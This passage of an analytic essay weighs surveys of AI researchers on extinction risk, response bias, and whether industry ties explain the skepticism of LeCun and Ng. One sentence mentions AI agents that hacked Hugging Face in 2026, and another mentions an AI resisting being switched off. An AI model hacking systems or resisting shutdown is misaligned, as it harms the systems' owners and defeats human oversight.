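O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. But they call the 3% in their own paper a "corrective" to the focus on speculative dangers, so neither team is neutral. Their open question has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents, but it doesn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is. A skeptic who wants to show that researchers consider the risk negligible needs that information.

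### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part in its survey, and about 96% of those UCL invited did not take part in UCL's. The results could be badly wrong if opinions about risk affected who replied, as they did in at least one case. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer them because he thought many took the point of view of an "AI-doomer".

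Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. If they make up 40% of respondents, they would make up only 25% of the field. For example, in a field with 25 such researchers and 75 others, if 20 of the 25 and 30 of the 75 responded, the first group would be 20 of the 50 respondents, or 40%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the real bias is much smaller. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in disgust halfway through. The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to want to promote the subject, and their median was also 5%. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. (Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential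 Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned.)

This shows fairly convincingly that enthusiasts for AI safety did not create the 5% median. It doesn't show that skeptics like Dietterich were rare. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that roughly 10% of non-respondents might have declined to take part because of their opinions, though it doubts that the number is so high. Even if it is, and all of them would have answered zero, they would be about 8.5% of everyone contacted. If the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the median for the whole field would still be about 5%. The median would be close to zero only if far more people who would have answered zero had declined to take part.

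Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, responding at 69% of the average rate, as were those in industry, at 61%. But industry and academic researchers both gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction, so a better balance between them would hardly have changed the result.

Less is known about the people who ignored the UCL invitation. O’Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely, and it could be considerable, since respondents weren't paid and the response rate was around 4%. I suspect people with strong feelings about AI's effects on society were more likely to reply, but it isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the 3%.

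### What AAAI members think about scaling

Dietterich later served on the panel behind AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of the association's community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. The report's introduction does not give the number of people invited, so we cannot compare the survey's response rate with those of the other surveys.

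Skeptics quote the result about capability. In O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. These percentages may not describe all 475 respondents, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, 31% chose embodied AI and slightly over 55% chose reasoning.

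The 76% figure supports LeCun and Mitchell, who both doubt that larger LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. But it is not evidence that researchers think AI is safe, or even that AGI is far away. A researcher could expect scaling to fail and a new method to succeed five years later, which is roughly what LeCun hopes his own company will achieve. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. If both results are roughly right, many researchers expect AGI to arrive through some other method.

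Opinions about AGI seem to affect opinions about risk. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. But the first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI does not necessarily make people cautious.

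### How old are the figures?

All these surveys are old by the standards of AI. The UCL team finished collecting answers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out. None of the respondents in any of the three surveys could have known about the agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026. AI Impacts conducted another round in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon", but in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) was still using the 2023 round to represent human researchers. (The paper put the same question to 241 language models, whose opinions are not much help in estimating what people think.)

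The last big change in researchers' expectations about AI did not make them much more concerned, though a new survey might still find a large increase. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved up from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and answers to the questions specifically about extinction barely changed.

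Two surveys from 2026 are much more recent, but both concern capability and its effects, not extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in June. It surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) between 20 April and 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

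The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. Both groups expected AI to have a bigger impact on society than they had nine months earlier. Among the experts, 57.5% thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

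The second is Anthropic's comparison of its staff with the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that AI would by then be able to do at least 80% of their present work. The samples were large, with 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). But people who choose to work at Anthropic, like the Harvard audience, are not a representative sample of AI researchers.

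Neither survey can be turned into an estimate of existential risk, because a researcher can give an early date for AGI and still see no danger in it. LeCun, for example, expects machines to match people in every domain but thinks the danger is nil. If the experts are right about 2050, though, it becomes harder to argue that the risk is too remote to act on, because 2050 is well within the careers of people now starting out in AI.

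### How many researchers agree with LeCun or Mitchell?

No survey has asked researchers whether they agree with either of them, but the spread of answers in the AI Impacts survey allows a rough estimate of how many share LeCun's view that the risk is close to zero.

For the question about the next 100 years, the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile answers) was 19.9 percentage points. Because people mostly give round numbers, the quartiles were most likely 0.1% and 20%, which would mean that about a quarter of respondents said 0.1% or less. For the basic question, the range was 19 points, which suggests quartiles of 1% and 20%.

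About a quarter of respondents seem to have thought the risk very small. Some of them would not go as far as LeCun or Ng, since even 0.1% is 10,000 times Ng's one in 10 million. But dismissive researchers may also have been less likely to reply. If the poll about non-respondents was right and 10% of non-respondents stayed away because they think the risk is zero, the share rises from 25% to about 31%. Probably between a fifth and a third of AI researchers held a near-zero view like LeCun's when AI Impacts asked them. His view is clearly in the minority, but far too common for him to be called a crank.

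Researchers who share Mitchell's position are harder to count because it has several parts. Her doubts about current methods may be the majority view, if the AAAI figure of 76% is representative. Most researchers also share her priorities, at least in that they worry more about other harms. But she also claims that existential risk is negligible for the foreseeable future, and many of the 76% would not accept that.

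A rough way to measure agreement with her is to count people who expect scaling to fail and also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. About 42% of AI Impacts respondents met the second condition. If the two surveys described the same population, the share meeting both would have to be between 18% and 42%, and it would be 32% if the two opinions were unrelated. They are probably related, since someone who doubts that AI will become powerful has less reason to fear it. The best guess is therefore a bit over a third.

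Even this might be too low. In its question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that superhuman AI will exist, so a researcher who thinks it is centuries away might well have answered 10% and still agreed with Mitchell about everything that matters now. But Mitchell has become less sure about the future since 2023, and some researchers who agreed with her then may have too.

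## Do industry positions explain the skeptics' views?

Some people think EA's money created the fear of AI, while others think industry money explains why LeCun and Ng worry so little about it. LeCun spent about 12 years at Meta and then started an AI company. Ng backs AI startups, sells AI courses and sits on Amazon's board. Skeptics with no ties to EA can still be biased by their financial interests in AI.

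The accusation that industry positions explain the skeptics' views can mean that the skeptics would gain from other people believing their claims (interest), that this interest has changed what they believe (influence), or that they don't believe what they say (insincerity). Interests are mostly a matter of public record, but insincerity is almost impossible to prove without a leaked email or a confession. Influence is the hardest to judge, because even the person concerned may not be aware of it.

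### Who has worked for whom?

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His new company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris and raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. DoNews' *杨立昆*, a Chinese page of dated headlines about LeCun, lists the round under March 2026, with a company valuation of $3.5 billion and Nvidia and Samsung among the investors.

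LeCun has also moved into venture capital. Dina (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours* that a new firm, Extelligence Invest, announced him as a partner in July 2026, then scrapped its fund within eight hours over undisclosed "exclusive relationships". The next month he joined 224 Ventures, which manages over $100 million and invests $1 million to $5 million in each young AI company it backs. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* that most of the fund's investors are AI insiders.

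Ng's positions are easy to document because Amazon has to describe its directors to shareholders. The dates in the table below come from Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026). Ng is still on the board. Shareholders elected all 11 nominees, including Ng, in May 2026, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), and they serve until the next annual meeting.

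| Person | Position | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | Professor, New York University | Since 2003 |
| LeCun | Head of AI research, then chief AI scientist, Facebook (now Meta) | December 2013 to late 2025 |
| LeCun | Executive chairman, AMI Labs | Since December 2025 |
| LeCun | 224 Ventures | Since August 2026 |
| Ng | Founding lead, Google Brain | 2011 to 2012 |
| Ng | Co-founder of Coursera (online courses), co-chief executive until 2014, then chairman | Since January 2012 |
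| Ng | Chief scientist, Baidu, the Chinese search company | May 2014 to April 2017 |
| Ng | Founder and head, DeepLearning.AI (AI courses) | Since June 2017 |
| Ng | Founder of LandingAI (software that analyses images), chief executive until 2024, then executive chairman | Since October 2017 |
| Ng | Managing general partner, AI Fund, which helps entrepreneurs build AI companies | Since January 2018 |
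| Ng | Director, Amazon | Since April 2024 |
| Ng | Managing partner, AI Aspire (advice on AI strategy) | Since July 2025 |

Ng is also an adjunct professor at Stanford.

The academic skeptics have less at stake. Mitchell works for the Santa Fe Institute, a nonprofit research centre. The US National Science Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a 2023 paper on abstract reasoning that she co-wrote. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton, where Kapoor did his doctoral research after working as an engineer at Facebook. Columbia University and the Knight Foundation, a charity, set up the institute that published their essay on normal technology. Jordan's main employers have been Berkeley and Inria, but he has also worked part-time for Amazon through its Scholars programme for academics.

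None of these four needs AI to be harmless in order to be paid. They do have reputations to protect. Mitchell has a popular book and a newsletter about what AI cannot do, and Narayanan and Kapoor called their book *AI Snake Oil*. It would be embarrassing for any of them if AI turned out to be as powerful as the companies say. (Hinton and Bengio would be embarrassed in the opposite case.)

### Which claims would make LeCun and Ng money?

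Critics usually make the vague accusation that LeCun and Ng say AI is safe because they work in the industry. The more exact hypothesis is that they call the risk of extinction negligible because they profit when people believe it, and that they would say something else if they didn't profit. Whether they do profit depends on their positions in the industry.

| Interest | Claim it favors most | Does it favor "no extinction risk"? |
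| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, 2013 to 2025 | Companies should be free to give powerful models away | Yes, because fear of extinction is a reason to restrict such models |
| AMI Labs | LLMs are a dead end | Only indirectly, by discouraging strict rules for all advanced AI |
| 224 Ventures and AI Fund | Startups can do well with AI, and regulation should not burden them | Yes, for the same reason |
| Coursera and DeepLearning.AI | AI is worth learning | Somewhat, since frightened students may stay away |
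| Amazon | Amazon's cloud business, its own models and Anthropic will all thrive | Unclear |

Of the skeptics' industry positions, the one at AMI Labs is the most misunderstood. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) explains that the company builds world models because it believes language models alone will never reason like people. It will find customers and investors more easily if they share this belief. But the belief doesn't settle whether AI is an existential risk. The better technology LeCun hopes to build could still kill everyone even if LLMs are a dead end, and LLMs could also lead to superintelligence that turns out to be safe.

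AMI Labs would arguably benefit from public fear of LLMs. LeCun says that LLMs are hard to control and that the company's designs will be safe by construction. Warning that LLMs might kill people would therefore be a strong sales pitch for AMI Labs, but he doesn't use it. The pitch would be risky, though, because frightened governments might also regulate world models.

LeCun's commercial interest is much clearer when he talks about his competitors. In June 2026 he called Elon Musk's company xAI "kind of a failure" and predicted a "big bubble explosion" unless AI labs raise their prices. Constantin (2026) points out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that he was selling the alternative to LLMs. If investors lose faith in LLMs, some of their money may go to AMI Labs, so it makes sense to discount these opinions more heavily than his opinion about extinction.

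### What does Ng's seat on Amazon's board mean?

Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, whose staff and chief executive have given some of the loudest warnings about AI. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it in non-voting shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values the stake at about $161 billion and reports that Amazon had paid about $18 billion.

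Ng held 1,984 Amazon shares in February 2026, out of about 10.75 billion. His indirect share of the Anthropic stake is therefore worth:

$161 billion × 1,984 ÷ 10.75 billion ≈ $30,000

Any unvested share awards would add to that. Still, this is not much money for someone who has founded several companies. His duties as a director probably matter more, because directors are supposed to act in the company's interest and usually avoid embarrassing it in public.

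It isn't clear what Amazon would like Ng to say about extinction. He thinks the warnings are good publicity for the companies that issue them. If he is right, Amazon profits from the warnings he attacks, but if they lead to rules that slow Anthropic down, Amazon benefits from his reassurance. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between 2026 and 2036, however much computing capacity it uses, while Amazon sells its own Nova models in competition with Anthropic's. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that such arrangements create conflicts of interest that are hard to predict fully.

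AI Fund gives Ng a much clearer interest. Small AI companies often build on models that larger ones have released, sometimes for free, so they would suffer if fear of extinction led governments to restrict those models. Ng's position that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself suits these small companies well. This is a reason to be cautious about his views on regulation and a weaker reason to distrust his views on extinction, although the two are connected.

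### Who accuses whom?

Ng makes the best-known accusation against the people who warn of extinction. In his 2023 statement to the Senate forum, he wrote that large companies hype fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new entrants. Rich companies can meet expensive safety requirements more easily, so the motive is coherent. In September 2026 he said that the industry was doing this again, to get publicity and shape regulation. Constantin notes that Ng had worked with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, earlier in their careers. But Constantin's publication had looked into the wave of posts that followed Coxon's resignation and found people imitating one another, with no sign of coordination.

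Hinton answered the accusation on X in October 2023, writing that his departure from Google did not fit the theory of a conspiracy by big technology companies, because he had left to speak freely about the threat. That is a good reply for Hinton himself, but it doesn't clear the companies, which could exploit a warning he gives honestly.

LeCun's most quoted accusation was aimed at Amodei's forecasts of job losses, not at warnings of extinction, as Capacity reports. In May 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives, because they gain when their products sound powerful. He had also written that on the effects of AI on jobs, people should ask economists and not listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me". Because he includes himself, this is more consistent than most accusations about motives.

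LeCun explains the extinction warnings very differently from Ng, who thinks they are a clever business strategy. LeCun thinks the people giving the warnings believe them. He told Forlini that Amodei is "completely deluded" and that telling people AI could kill them all is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Ng and LeCun could both be right about different people, but not about Amodei. If LeCun is right, self-interest does not explain Amodei's warnings, and critics need to show that Amodei's reasons are bad.

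Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, sides with Ng. According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and said that AI leaders who warn of one must have ulterior reasons. But Huang's company sells the chips that AI labs use, and few people would lose more from a slowdown, so by his own standard his view should be dismissed too. Nvidia has also invested in companies on both sides of the argument, LeCun's AMI Labs and Amodei's Anthropic, so its investments can't settle who is right.

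The skeptics' critics reply that LeCun and Ng are protecting their companies from regulation. This reply has the same weakness as the skeptics' own charge of self-interest, because it identifies an interest and only assumes that the interest influenced their views.

The science writer Philip Ball distinguishes more carefully between influence and insincerity. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, but accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he contends that technology companies cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. Their belief would then be sincere, even though the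 industry shaped it. This explanation is quite hard to refute, because a sincere belief in the danger becomes further evidence that the myth has worked. A critic of the skeptics could similarly argue that LeCun has spent his life building AI and has convinced himself that it is safe.

### Did their views come before their jobs?

Ng's ties to Amazon cannot have caused his skepticism, because the skepticism came first. In 2015 he compared fears of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and he published his letter on extinction in June 2023. Amazon first invested in Anthropic that September, and Ng joined Amazon's board in April 2024.

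But Ng had been working in industry since 2011 and was Baidu's chief scientist when he made the remark about Mars, so his opinion can't be compared with one he held before he had any commercial interest in AI. The same is true of LeCun. He joined Facebook in December 2013, and hardly anyone asked machine-learning researchers about extinction until the subject became widely discussed, after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

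LeCun does pass the test on language models. He published his alternative design in 2022, three years before AMI Labs existed and while his employer was investing heavily in LLMs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 2026 he was saying he had left Meta to build world models because he considered LLMs a dead end. The company cannot explain an opinion that led to its creation, but with a billion dollars at stake, it does give him a financial reason not to change his mind.

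The same standard should apply to concerned experts. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with money from Open Philanthropy and others, so he is no longer strictly unaffiliated. But he began warning about AI in 2023, so that money cannot have caused him to start.

Passing this test does not rule out all bias, because companies and funders may choose people whose views already suit them. Suppose a quarter of AI researchers think the risk is close to zero, and companies that dislike regulation mostly promote those researchers. Even if nobody has changed their mind or lied, the public will hear from them far more than their share of the field justifies, because companies pay for press officers and conference stages.

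### Did leaving Meta change LeCun's mind?

LeCun was as dismissive of AI existential risk as ever in his interview with Forlini, almost a year after he left Meta. If he had been repeating Meta's position, he might have stopped once the company no longer paid him.

Loyalty to Meta is an unlikely reason. In January 2026, according to a headline on DoNews, he criticised the company's AI strategy, accused it of faking test results for its Llama 4 model, and complained that his new 28-year-old boss knew nothing. If he was willing to say this about a former employer, he would presumably also be willing to say that its products could kill people.

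This is decent evidence that LeCun was sincere at Meta, but weaker evidence about whether his job influenced his views. He went straight from one AI company to another, so he never had a period without a commercial interest, and both companies benefit from light regulation. People also don't drop beliefs they have defended in public for a decade just because they leave a job.

Ng has changed employers more often, leaving Google in 2012 and Baidu in 2017, and his position has stayed much the same. Constantin remarks that even his wording has barely changed since 2023. Nothing suggests that he adapts his opinion to each new employer. But all of his ventures depend on people adopting AI, so if that shared interest influences his views, his moves between employers would not reveal it.

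Hinton's departure from Google is the obvious comparison. He resigned in 2023 to be freer to talk about the dangers of AI, as Ball recounts. People often take this as proof that he changed his view once he was free of Google's money. In fact he became worried while he was still there and then left. (He was also 75, and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work.)

Hinton's case shows that a job can affect what people say without affecting what they think. Google had not asked him to deny the danger, but he evidently felt that he could not discuss it properly while he worked there. LeCun did not have this problem at Meta, because his opinion suited the company. So if companies discouraged candour in those years, they did so mostly among worried scientists, and a count of public statements by company scientists would have underestimated how many were worried.

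That effect is probably weaker now. Hubinger, for example, gave his warning while working at Anthropic.

### Do people without these interests agree?

Industry positions do not seem to explain skepticism, since it is not rare among people who don't hold them. Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor have no large financial stake in reassuring people about AI risk. Tony Zador, who wrote the Scientific American essay with LeCun, works at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute.

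Survey data are better evidence here than any list of names. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate. If working for a company strongly affected researchers' views, the two medians should have differed. The comparison is imperfect because many academics do consulting or hope for a job in industry. Company employment could also make some people more worried and others less worried, leaving the median unchanged.

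However, the academics mostly defend a weaker claim than LeCun and Ng do. Among the famous skeptics, the most confident have the most money at stake, as one would expect if financial interests influenced their views.

It could also be a coincidence, since half a dozen people are too few to establish a pattern. Confident people may also be more likely to start companies. Most of the survey respondents who gave near-zero estimates presumably don't run a venture fund.

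### Do people with the same interests disagree?

Some of the people with the most to gain from AI are also among the most worried about it. Anthropic's stock-market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion, more than 400 times the valuation of Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, and its seven co-founders still control it through a special share. If a financial interest in AI reliably made people optimistic about extinction risk, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei would be among the least worried people in the field. Hinton and Ng both worked for Google Brain and came to opposite conclusions about the risk.

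Ng would answer that the warnings are part of the business. Ball suggests that alarm can work as salesmanship, whether or not anyone intends it, because a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful. If so, one would expect Anthropic to stress the danger most when it is selling shares. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's draft prospectus, finds that the document mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as routine, and presents Anthropic as a normal company.

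Mowshowitz is a blogger who worries about AI and wanted stronger language, so he may have been quick to find the prospectus too mild. Lawyers also tend to make prospectuses dull. Still, the document suggests that Anthropic has an interest in reassuring investors when it has something to sell them. This fits LeCun's remark about the worst marketing campaign but not Ng's theory.

Lab staff have taken positions that could cost them money. Coxon left before his shares vested. In the days after he resigned, other lab employees urged a slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A slowdown would probably make their own shares less valuable, so their urging it is good evidence that they are sincere.

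Anthropic gives up less by holding its official position. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down much on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Such an agreement might keep today's leading companies ahead, which is close to what Ng suspects.

A better version of the hypothesis sorts companies by how they make money instead of treating the industry as one group. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose heads signed the extinction statement, kept their best models private, while Meta, whose leaders did not sign, was giving its models away. Rules on who may release a powerful model would have hurt Meta far more than the other three. Huang, who sells chips to everyone, sees no danger at all. The leaders' opinions therefore fit their business models rather well.

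This is the best evidence that interests matter. But people who fear AI also have a good reason to keep powerful models private, so the belief may have shaped the business. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company. It is harder to tell at Meta, because LeCun supported open research on principle and also worked for a company that profited from it. We can't separate the two motives from his statements alone.

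### How much does industry money change research?

Nobody has measured how much company money affects opinions about extinction, but there are good measurements from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined studies that compared drug and device research paid for by manufacturers with research paid for by others. The manufacturers' studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion that favored the product. They seemed equally well conducted by the usual criteria, but their written conclusions matched their own results less often. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a much larger effect in 1998, when they examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that it does not, compared with 10 of the other 75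 (13%).

The drug figure does not apply directly to LeCun or Ng. A manufacturer can choose the dose, the comparison drug and which results to publish, and it always wants a result that favors its drug. LeCun's view doesn't come from a study that a company designed, and AI companies don't all want the same answer about extinction. The tobacco reviews are a closer match because the reviewers were interpreting evidence that everyone could see. There is even less evidence to constrain interpretations of extinction risk, so interests may influence them more. But tobacco companies also sought out scientists who already agreed with them, so the gap between 94% and 13% partly reflects whom they picked.

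These figures are all group averages, so they cannot show which members of a group were influenced. Two of the 31 reviewers with tobacco ties concluded that passive smoking was harmful, and ten reviewers without such ties wrongly concluded that it was not.

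## What else do the skeptics have in common?

Skeptics with different employers can still share a bias. They may have borrowed the same theory of what LLMs lack, learned the same lesson from past AI hype, reacted against the same movement, or never studied the case for concern. Any of these would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right, because a single mistake could account for several opinions, but it would not show that they are wrong.

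### A shared theory of what LLMs lack

Many skeptics believe that LLMs do not really understand the world, and they draw on one another's work to argue this. In her 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell quotes a 2022 article by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". She also quotes Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles real professional work, and discusses the idea of AI as a "normal technology".

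Mitchell quotes LeCun to represent one side of a debate, but she gives her own reasons for taking that side, such as the way people actively look for information and care about the results. She would presumably keep those reasons if LeCun changed his mind, so her view doesn't depend on his. She relies more on Kapoor and Narayanan. She uses their argument that nobody can forecast whether AI will automate a particular job, since no test can imitate the messiness of the real world, and if they are wrong about that, she is too.

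Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts the weakness in today's models that Mitchell emphasises, but he still expects something very powerful. She quotes him as saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also thinks that a system cannot predict text well without learning about the world, and he now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence.

Ng is a more important exception, because he is a skeptic who rejects the theory. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter he wrote soon after his 2023 conversation with Hinton, he says that there is no scientific test for understanding but that LLMs do understand the world "to some extent". His main evidence is an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board.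 They found that the network's internal activity represented the position of the pieces and the legal moves. Ng concludes that the model had built a world model and was not just parroting its training data.

The Othello experiment shows that a system can build a world model by predicting sequences. But an Othello board has only 64 squares and the moves determine the position completely, so the experiment doesn't establish that LLMs have a good model of everything people write about. Mitchell could accept the result and still argue that LLMs' world models are very different from ours.

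Ng and Hinton both hoped that researchers who came to agree on whether LLMs understand anything would come closer to agreeing on the risks. Ng's letter also counts against that hope, because he and Hinton already agreed that LLMs understand something and still disagree strongly about the risk of extinction.

So the theory is a common cause of some of the skeptics' views, but not all. If LLMs turn out to understand far more than LeCun, Mitchell and Marcus think, all three lose an important premise. Ng's argument would be unaffected, and Narayanan and Kapoor's would be weakened less than one might expect, because it rests largely on how slowly institutions adopt new technology.

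### Lessons from earlier hype

AI has a long history of confident predictions that failed, and older researchers remember many of them. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Mitchell sees the latest forecasts from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman as part of the same tradition.

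In 2019 Jordan published two articles criticising the term "artificial intelligence", and he told Cerf it was obvious even then that the term would lead to the present "hysteria". Mitchell also objects to the name, which she calls AI's "original sin". They could easily have reached this opinion separately, but both were watching people in the same field make the same promises.

Past hype is a reason to distrust anyone who gives a date for human-level AI. It is less useful for judging the danger, because Simon's and Hinton's failed forecasts were about when machines would match people, not what would happen afterwards. A list of failed forecasts, like a list of worried experts, also includes only cases that support its conclusion. It leaves out the times AI did better than people expected, and Mitchell herself admits she has been surprised by how far LLMs have come.

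Experience of hype doesn't separate the two sides very well either. Hinton is older than Jordan and lived through the same "AI winters", the periods when enthusiasm and funding collapsed. He told Mounk that in the last century almost everybody in AI tried to base it on logic. Neural networks were the unpopular alternative, and they later became the dominant approach. Someone with Hinton's career might reasonably conclude that experts are too quick to dismiss a technology that is about to work. But LeCun also worked on neural networks when they were unpopular, and he came to a different conclusion about the danger.

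Most ordinary skeptics are probably too young for this explanation. In Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, academic researchers had a median of only about five years' professional experience in machine learning. Few of them can have worked through an AI winter, although they may have heard about one. One respondent complained that a forecast based on growing computing power sounded like the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level intelligence by extrapolating the number of transistors on a chip.

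### Reacting against effective altruism

People outside EA can still be influenced by it, because they can form their views in opposition to the movement. A critic who rejected whatever effective altruists believe would call AI safe if they said it was dangerous, and dangerous if they said it was safe. He would have no ties to EA, but his opinion would contain no information about AI that theirs did not.

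Some of the skeptics clearly dislike effective altruism (EA). LeCun, who calls EA "super toxic", also told Forlini that it was a "complete disaster". He pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and said that her brother Dario is "totally into it". Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist. Family ties are fair to mention when someone claims to be independent of EA, but they have no bearing on whether an AI could resist being switched off.

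Jordan is hostile to the broader culture around AI. He compares the young people at AI companies to Parisians in 1920s cafés, gathering to talk about grand science-fiction ideas, and blames reckless experiments on the "libertarian lunatics of Silicon Valley". This hostility seems to affect how he judges individual scientists. When Cerf asked why Hinton and Bengio both warn of an existential risk, Jordan said Bengio was "a little different" because he takes action and works directly on safety, but dismissed Hinton as someone who had never created a company that offered real services. Neither remark addresses the warning itself, though Jordan goes on to criticise Hinton's reasoning.

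The dislike may also result from the skepticism. Anyone who thinks that extinction from AI is a fantasy will naturally disapprove of a movement that spends large sums on preventing it. The timing supports this reading for LeCun and Ng. Ng made his remark about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, before most people had heard of EA. LeCun's 2019 argument with Russell was about objectives and off switches, not about the people who worried about them. The political attacks on EA in September 2026 came too late to have caused either man's skepticism, though they may make it harder for him to change his mind in public.

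Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with the forecasters behind "AI 2027" and still disagreed with them about superintelligence afterwards. Skepticism therefore does not require antipathy, which probably explains the tone of the dispute better than its content.

Contempt for effective altruism (EA) could still do some damage indirectly, because people seldom study the literature of a movement they despise, and much of the literature on AI risk comes from EA or from people close to it.

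### Have the skeptics studied the arguments?

Concerned experts often suspect that skeptics do not know the case for concern. Field ran a survey to test this during an AI safety research fellowship in Cambridge, and the fellowship funded the work. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also contacted about 100 PhD students, some 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers who had taken part in the fellowship. He received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry.

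Field asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or have only heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that become more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

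The 21% in the abstract are the respondents who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Some of the 63% had heard of it too, so the abstract wrongly suggests that only 21% had. The true figures are still striking, because instrumental convergence is central to the case that Russell and Hinton make. However, many respondents were also unfamiliar with fairly standard ideas from their own field. For example, 41% had at most heard the name of Markov random fields, a way of modelling how variables depend on one another.

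Respondents then rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These seven are the most relevant to existential risk:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
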